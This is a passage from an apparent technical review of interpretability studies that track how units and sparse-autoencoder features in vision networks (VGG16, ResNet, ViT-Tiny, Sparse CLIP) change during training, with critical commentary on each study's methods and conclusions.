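| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (0.045) | 1.82 (4), 1.32 (70), 1.54 (71), 1.80 (100) |

Between epochs 12 and 13, the pattern of the VGG16 trained at the higher learning rate became about 27 times narrower. Nearly all the units in its last convolutional layer now responded mainly to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs didn't restore the lost concepts. In the ConvNeXt, over 30% of the last layer's units responded to backgrounds. The InceptionV3 lost most of its accuracy at epoch 70 but recovered within a few epochs.

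The team suggests using the map to decide when to stop a failing run. It would stop networks like the VGG16 and the ConvNeXt, and it attributes InceptionV3's recovery to the many concepts that network still had. The VGG16 is a clear case, but the entropies of the ConvNeXt and InceptionV3 don't fit this advice. InceptionV3's entropy had fallen to 1.32 when it began to recover, below the ConvNeXt's 1.52, so entropy alone can't show which runs are unable to recover. It also isn't clear that the map gives an earlier warning than the accuracy curve, which was already falling in the VGG16.

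Overfitting is a different kind of failure, in which a network learns its training pictures without becoming equally good at new ones. Park and colleagues made a VGG16 overfit by removing dropout. By epoch 30 it got 99% of training pictures right but only 37% of test pictures. They also made a ConvNeXt overfit by removing weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows the average distance units moved on the map, in ten-thousandths, while training accuracy rose by 25 points.

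| Network | From 25% to 50% accuracy | From 50% to 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, normal | 2.08 | 2.90 |
| VGG16, overfitted | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| ConvNeXt, normal | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| ConvNeXt, overfitted | 1.48 | 1.27 |

The team concludes that concepts evolve more slowly in overfitted networks. For the VGG16, this is true relative to accuracy but not to time. The overfitted network's units moved 39% less than the normal network's in the second interval, as accuracy rose from 50% to 75%, presumably because it was memorising pictures. But the normal network took from epoch 21 to epoch 207 to make that gain, while the overfitted one must have taken fewer than 30 epochs, so its units moved more than three times as far per epoch. The ConvNeXt's differences of 1% and 5% are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

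### Do units pass from textures to objects?

The ResNet-18 run seems to contradict the AlexNet study, in which Bau and colleagues found no sign that late units detect textures before they detect objects. The studies differ in when they examined the network, what they counted as a match, how they chose labels and which architecture they used.

Timing could explain part of the disagreement. One epoch of the ResNet-18 run has 365,000 pictures, or about 1,426 iterations of 256 pictures. Epoch 10 ends near iteration 15,700. AlexNet's first object and part detectors appeared at about iteration 10,000, so the ResNet-18 snapshot full of textures comes from a period when AlexNet had few such detectors. However, Zhou and colleagues also had earlier AlexNet snapshots, including one at iteration 2,446. ResNet-18 has batch normalisation, which speeds up training, and this AlexNet did not, so a texture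 stage should come later in AlexNet and should appear in those earlier snapshots.

They could have missed it if the matches were weak. Network Dissection ignores any unit with an IoU of 0.04 or less, whereas Concept-Monitor's map shows every unit. The category counts in *Concept-Monitor* do use a threshold, and its appendix reports that the main conclusions hold at several values. But that check uses only the finished network, not the snapshot after the first epoch, which is what matters here.

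The labelling methods also treat textures differently. CLIP-Dissect normally averages a unit's activation map, which gives higher scores to patterns that fill the picture. In a map of 49 values, a zigzag pattern that produces an activation of 1 everywhere averages 1, while a small dog that produces 10 at four locations and 0 elsewhere averages 0.82, so the zigzags rank higher. Network Dissection keeps only the top 0.5% of activations, which would include the dog and probably exclude the zigzags.

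*Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) suggests that this matters in real networks. When the researchers generated textures from a network's activations, leaving out the strongest responses removed much of the structure and left more purely textural images. They conclude that strong responses mainly carry structure and weak ones texture. If so, a method that uses only the strongest responses will tend to find fewer textures. It can still find some, since Network Dissection identified many texture detectors in self-supervised AlexNets.

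Khan and colleagues repeat the ResNet-18 analysis with Network Dissection in their appendix, which could have separated the effect of the labelling method from that of the architecture. They report consistent results but give details only for the same three units, which again started close together and then moved apart. Two followed the same course as before. The third, unit 373, ended with a texture label from CLIP-Dissect but the label "amphitheatre" from Network Dissection. Rows of seats look like stripes, so both labels could describe the same response, but one counts as a texture and the other as a scene. A comparison with AlexNet would need the number of units with texture labels at each epoch, which can't be worked out from three units.

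The units' starting close together is also weak evidence, because low scores alone can produce it. For example, a unit's IoU might be 0.03 for "striped" and 0.005 for each of Broden's other 1,196 concepts. If the team kept T at 0.01, "striped" gets only 1% of the weight, and the unit sits near the average of all the words. If the IoU for "striped" later rises to 0.15, its weight rises to 99.9%, and the unit moves across the map to the word "striped" even though its label hasn't changed. Some of the early spreading in both studies may therefore show units becoming more selective for the concepts they already matched best.

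Architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ConceptEvo's examples include a VGG16, which like AlexNet has no skip connections, and some of that network's units went from responding to simple patterns to responding to parts of people. But Park and colleagues selected these units because they mattered for predicting a class, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for the same shift without labels in *Shape or Texture*. They used a style-transfer program to give photographs new textures, then measured how strongly each unit's responses correlated across pairs of pictures with the same shape but different textures, and across pairs with the same texture but different shapes. From these correlations they estimated how many of a layer's dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture.

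They applied this to 18 checkpoints from a ResNet-50's 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. In the last stage, the estimate for texture fell and the estimate for shape rose. In a trained standard ResNet-50, this layer still had about twice as many texture dimensions as shape dimensions (692 to 349). The two estimates are linked because the formula divides a fixed number of dimensions between shape, texture and everything else, so a stronger response to shape lowers the texture estimate even if the response to texture hasn't changed.

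In a second test, they trained a small additional network to outline objects from the ResNet-50's activations. After 10 epochs it reached 97% of its final score for outlines alone and 88% of its final score for outlines with the correct category. Most of the information about shape was therefore present early, which is consistent with the ResNet-18 run. The checkpoints were about five epochs apart, so neither test can show what happened during the first epoch.

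Texture information remains in the network as objects emerge. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) tracked Broden's textures after every epoch of a ResNet-50's training on ImageNet. For each texture, it took the direction from the average activation over all pictures to the average over pictures of that texture, and tested how well this direction separated pictures of the texture from other pictures. Accuracy kept rising during training, jumped when the learning rate dropped, and was higher in the early and middle layers than in the late ones. Single units could therefore lose their texture labels while the layer gets better at distinguishing textures. The study didn't track objects, so it can't show whether textures or objects came first.

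The units may also have responded to textures before training began, because some units in the pruning experiment had texture labels while their weights were still at their random starting values. *IRIS* (2026) found a similar pattern for line orientation in OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer. Its early layers became more selective for orientation very early in training, while its deep layers gradually became less selective than they had been with random weights.

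If the same is true of the ResNet-18, "textures first" describes how its late units started, not a stage they reached through training. That would also fit the AlexNet result if the initial responses to texture were too weak to reach an IoU of 0.04. Labelling both networks with both methods, before training and several times during the first epoch, would test this explanation.

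## Vision transformers: features followed by epoch and layer

A unit keeps its place in the network throughout training, so AlexNet's unit 138 is in the same position at every checkpoint. Single units are less promising to follow in a transformer, however. The activation function that probably ties concepts to units in convolutional networks doesn't act on the list of numbers that one transformer layer passes to the next, so training is less likely to align concepts with single positions in that list.

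Recent studies therefore follow features, which are directions found by sparse autoencoders, instead of units. Each checkpoint and layer needs its own autoencoder, and feature 20 in one has no connection with feature 20 in another, so researchers have to find every feature again in each one. The features also come without labels.

### Two ways to find a feature again

In August 2026, a team at the University of Tartu released *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, which follows features through the training of ViT-Tiny, a small transformer with 12 layers of 192 units. They trained it on ImageNet for 300 epochs, and it reached 72.55% accuracy. They studied only the class token, an extra list of 192 numbers that collects information from all the patches and that the network uses to produce its answer.

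For each sampled checkpoint and layer, the team trained an autoencoder on the class tokens of 100,000 training pictures. If x is the class token for one picture, the autoencoder calculates 960 feature activations, z, and rebuilds the token from them:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Vz + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the autoencoder learns W, V, b and c. Each column of V is the direction of one feature. In a batch of n pictures, the autoencoder uses only the 32 × n largest activations to rebuild the tokens, so an average of 32 features are active per picture.

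Suppose a feature comes from one epoch and layer, A, and the team wants to know whether it is also present at another, B. They calculated two scores from the network's responses to ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures:

- **Fixed autoencoder.** Apply A's autoencoder to the class tokens from B, and correlate the feature's activations there with its activations at A.
- **Independent autoencoders.** Correlate the feature's activations at A with those of every feature that B's own autoencoder found, and take the highest correlation.

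Both scores use rank correlation, which compares how the pictures are ordered by activation, not the size of the activations. If the network rotates its activations between A and B, the fixed autoencoder reads along the wrong direction and may miss a feature that is still there. Independent autoencoders can still match the feature after a rotation, but only if B's autoencoder has learned it. The team used the higher of the two scores.

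This makes losing a feature less likely but a false match more likely. If a terrier feature disappears, for example, a feature for dogs in general may become its best match. Two features at A can also match the same feature at B. As a check, the team looked at the pictures for one feature from layer 8 at epoch 1. The top images of its best matches at later checkpoints all showed tube-like objects, which is encouraging, but this is a single selected example.

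Ties can distort the rank correlations, as the team acknowledges. With 32 of 960 features active per picture, a typical feature is inactive on about 97% of the pictures, and all of these tie at zero.

The autoencoder can also cause a failed match. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". The Tartu team trained one autoencoder per checkpoint and layer, and stopped training each one after 150 epochs because training them fully would have taken too much compute. Some autoencoder features may also never become active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which studied fully trained transformers, added a term to the loss to make such features active. The Tartu team did not try to revive inactive features, so a feature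 could seem to vanish between two epochs because one autoencoder failed to find it.

### What counts as migration

The team says that a feature migrates when the layer where it is easiest to detect changes during training. They measured this in three steps:

1. Take the feature's scores at every layer and epoch, set negative scores to zero, and discard any that are no more than half of its best score away from the reference point.
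2. At each epoch, average the numbers of the remaining layers (0 to 11), giving layer ℓ a weight proportional to exp(S), where S is its score. The result is the feature's centre.
3. Compare the centre in the first 5% of the epochs in which the feature is active with the centre in the last 5%. The difference is the drift, which is negative if the centre moved toward earlier layers.

A feature counts as migrating if it drifts by more than one layer. It counts as stable if it drifts by less than half a layer and at least 70% of its weight stays within one layer of its main position. Features that match too many layers form a separate group, called spread. This group includes a feature that always matches four layers equally well, but not one that matches only three.

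The weights in step 2 are fairly even. Two layers with scores of 0.8 and 0.5 get 57% and 43% of the weight, so the centre depends mainly on which layers pass the cut-off. As a result, a feature can count as migrating even if its original layer still matches it as well as before. Suppose a feature matches only layer 8 for the first half of its lifetime, and layers 5, 6, 7 and 8 equally well for the second half. Its centre moves from 8 to 6.5, a drift of −1.5, and its average concentration is just high enough that it doesn't count as spread. It would therefore count as migrating toward earlier layers.

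The cut-off is also set at half of each feature's own best score, so a feature whose best score is only 0.1 has a cut-off of 0.05. A feature that never reappears convincingly therefore still gets a path through the layers, and that path could count as a migration.

### Movement toward earlier layers

The team took features from all 12 layers at 138 different epochs, most of them in the first hundred. Movement toward deeper layers was rare, never affecting more than about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch. Movement toward earlier layers was more common, especially in the first part of training. It was strongest among features from early layers and early epochs, where the average drift was about −2.5 layers. Because these results cover all the active features at each point, they are much better evidence of a general pattern than the histories of six AlexNet units.

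A feature found in layer 0 can still have drifted toward earlier layers, because drift is measured over all the epochs in which the feature appears. For example, a feature that an autoencoder finds in layer 0 at epoch 200 may have best matched layer 4 at epoch 20. Features found at epoch 1 mostly moved from around layers 3–5 to layers 1–3. Those found at epochs 100, 200 and 300 mostly started beyond layer 4 and ended one to three layers earlier.

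Deep layers were the first to have a high share of stable features. Early layers became more stable as training went on, but never as stable as the deep ones.

"Stable" here means that a feature stays in the same place for as long as it lasts, even if that is brief. In early training, features from the middle and deep layers tended to disappear quickly, while features from some early layers lasted for much of training without being stable. A deep layer could therefore replace most of its features and still score well if each one stayed in place until it disappeared. Early layers are also at a disadvantage because they had more spread features, which can't count as stable. The team suggests that skip connections help early features last. Skip connections would also make an early feature detectable in many layers at once.

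The team repeated the experiment with Mixed 10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten broad categories, and found similar overall patterns, but this time the features that moved toward earlier layers came mainly from late layers instead of early ones. They trained one network on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

They also argue that ViT-Tiny can stand in for larger transformers, because centered kernel alignment shows that the layers of small and large ones are similar. This argument is weak because the comparison they cite used fully trained networks, which may have developed in different orders before reaching similar states. They also acknowledge that two layers can score as similar on this measure while containing different features.

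### Do deep or early layers settle first?

The training settings could have produced much of the order that the team found. They used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a coefficient of 0.75, which means that each layer learns at 0.75 times the rate of the layer above it. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) confirms the usual direction: the last layer keeps its full learning rate, and the first gets a very small one. The first and last of 12 layers are 11 steps apart:

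0.75¹¹ = 0.042

If the team followed this convention, the first layer's learning rate was about 4% of the last layer's, and the sixth layer's was about 18%. Larger gradients in the early layers could hardly have made up for this, because the training algorithm, AdamW, largely evens out differences in gradient size.

This setting makes more sense in fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022), whose recipe the team followed, lists coefficients of 0.85 and 0.75 for transformers pretrained on unlabeled images. A low learning rate protects the useful features in the early layers of such a network, but a network with random weights has no features to protect. Others have also used the setting for ordinary training, and *An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2024) includes it in a supervised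 recipe for ViT-Tiny, but it is a poor choice for an experiment that compares how layers develop.

Early layers that learn slowly could explain both main findings. Deep layers would form features first, and the same features would become detectable in earlier layers as those caught up. The early layers would also still be changing after the deep ones had settled. The Tartu network was less accurate than the ViT-Tiny that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch, which reached 75.8%. This would fit the same explanation, though other settings also differed.

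The effect could also go the other way, because a layer with a low learning rate changes less from one epoch to the next and might look more stable. Only a second run with the same learning rate in every layer would show the direction of the effect. The Mixed 10 run can't, because it used the same training recipe. The learning rate may also help explain why migration was concentrated in early training. In all layers, the rate fell along a cosine curve to about a quarter of its peak by epoch 200 and close to zero by the end, so every kind of change should have slowed down.

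Earlier work on convolutional networks found the opposite order. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer during training with its own final state. Their method treats every unit as the list of its outputs over a set of pictures. It keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each state, then mixes them linearly to find pairs, one from each state, that correlate as strongly as possible. The layer's score is the average of these correlations:

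ρ̄ = (1/m) × Σ ρᵢ

where m is the size of the smaller of the two sets. A score of 1 means that the layer already contains its final information, perhaps in a different linear mixture. In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input approached their final state first. The very top layers were an exception.

Raghu and colleagues then applied this order by freezing layers one after another from the bottom up during training. In an eight-layer network, for example, the second layer would stop changing after a quarter of training. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new pictures, which suggests that the lower layers no longer needed to change much. A later conference paper, *Which Layer is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallow layers tend to converge faster than deep ones. It attributes this to flatter minima in the shallow layers, where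 steadier gradients allow faster learning.

The SVCCA results don't directly contradict the Tartu study, because SVCCA measures whether a layer's content is final, while the Tartu stability score measures whether features stay in one place. A deep layer that keeps replacing its features could be stable by the Tartu measure but far from its final state by SVCCA. An early layer could be in its final state while its features also become detectable in other layers, which would make them less stable by the Tartu measure. *IRIS* provides slight evidence from a transformer for the order found with SVCCA, since early layers became selective for line orientation very early in training. The Tartu results are therefore not enough to conclude that transformers learn from the top down.

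### Features for single classes

ImageNet's categories can supply rough labels for some autoencoder features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* defines a feature as class-specific if its strongest category activates it more than twice as much as the next one. A superclass feature is one for which two to ten categories stand out in this way and share an immediate parent term, as two breeds of terrier might. The table gives the counts at four reference epochs.

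| Epoch | Features | Class-specific | Superclass | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 (8%) | 0 | 755 |
| 100 | 959 | 259 (27%) | 22 | 678 |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 (31%) | 35 | 872 |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 (33%) | 42 | 903 |

The share of class-specific features quadrupled, with about three-quarters of the increase in the first 100 epochs. But one autoencoder has only 960 features, so the totals for epochs 200 and 300 must combine at least two layers, which the paper doesn't identify. The totals probably cover only a few layers, since all 12 together could have up to 11,520 features. If some layers have a larger share of class-specific features than others, the overall share would change when the mix of layers changes, even if the share within each layer stayed the same. Separate counts for each layer would show whether this happened.

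The autoencoder has only 960 features, so it can't have a separate one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The team suggests this may be why features in the deeper layers responded to many categories on ImageNet but to few on Mixed 10.

They found no clear relationship between a feature's type and its migration. They relate the rise in class-specific features to Network Dissection, which they say showed that convolutional networks learn low-level features earlier in training. But Bau and colleagues found low-level concepts mainly in the lower layers of a trained network, and their AlexNet snapshots gave no evidence that such concepts are learned first. The features in the table's last column also aren't necessarily low-level. A feature for tube-like objects could belong there, because tubes occur in many unrelated categories.

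### Sparse CLIP

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by making the network itself sparse. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) changed how they trained CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. They widened its output from 768 numbers to 55,296 and replaced negative values with zero. They kept CLIP's usual objective and didn't need a separate penalty to make the output sparse. In the sparser of their two main models, only about 260 of the numbers (0.47%) are active at a time. That model classified 77.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on those categories, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP they trained as a baseline.

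Each of the 55,296 features is a unit of the output layer, so it keeps the same index throughout training. The text encoder has the same 55,296 outputs, so the team named each feature by running 98,619 words through the encoder and finding those that activated the feature most. The method covers only the output layer, so it can't show whether a feature moves between layers.

Qin and colleagues examined the model after 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training to find out whether features start out responding only to pictures or only to text and later merge. For every feature, they measured how much of its activation came from pictures. After 1% of training, the distribution already looked much like the final one, with most features responding to both pictures and text. The paper plots this distribution for the whole set of features but doesn't give percentages.

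At 1% of training, features were active about ten times as often as at the end. A feature that responds to a large share of all inputs will respond to both pictures and text, even if the two are unrelated, so this overlap is weaker evidence of early links between pictures and words than it seems. The team did find that the top pictures and top words already agreed at this stage, but showed this only for selected features.

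The first checkpoint is also late in absolute terms. Sparse CLIP trained for six epochs on 2.2 billion captioned pictures, or about 13 billion examples, so it had processed about 130 million by the 1% mark. That is about a third of what ViT-Tiny processed in all 300 epochs. AlexNet's first object detectors appeared after 2.56 million pictures, equal to about 0.02% of Sparse CLIP's training. Separate features for pictures and text could therefore have formed and merged before the first checkpoint.

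Some features changed their concept completely between checkpoints:

| Feature | At first | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog rose" | red fruit and assorted animals | rose hips | dog roses and rose hips |
| 40397 | beards | Ryan Gosling | David Beckham |
| 38195 | sports pictures | football | Lionel Messi |

The Messi feature is an exception to the early sharing between pictures and text, because it responded only to pictures at first. Feature 10884 changed from eye make-up to conjunctivitis. Its top word became "conjunctivitis", but some of its top pictures still showed eye make-up, so its response to words may have changed more than its response to pictures. Qin and colleagues suggest that the model may distinguish poorly between make-up and inflamed eyes.

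When feature 40397 switched from Gosling to Beckham, another feature became the Gosling feature. Following a fixed feature shows how that unit changes, but someone following only feature 40397 would wrongly think the network had lost the concept of Gosling. With independent autoencoders, each feature is matched to the one with the most similar activations. This tracks the concept rather than the unit, so it would probably lead to the new Gosling feature.

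These histories are all selected examples. Qin and colleagues don't report how many of the 55,296 features changed their concept, and they leave open whether such changes reflect new knowledge or noise. Counting the changes would be fairly easy. Each feature keeps the same index across checkpoints, so correlating activations between checkpoints would work as well here as for AlexNet's units.
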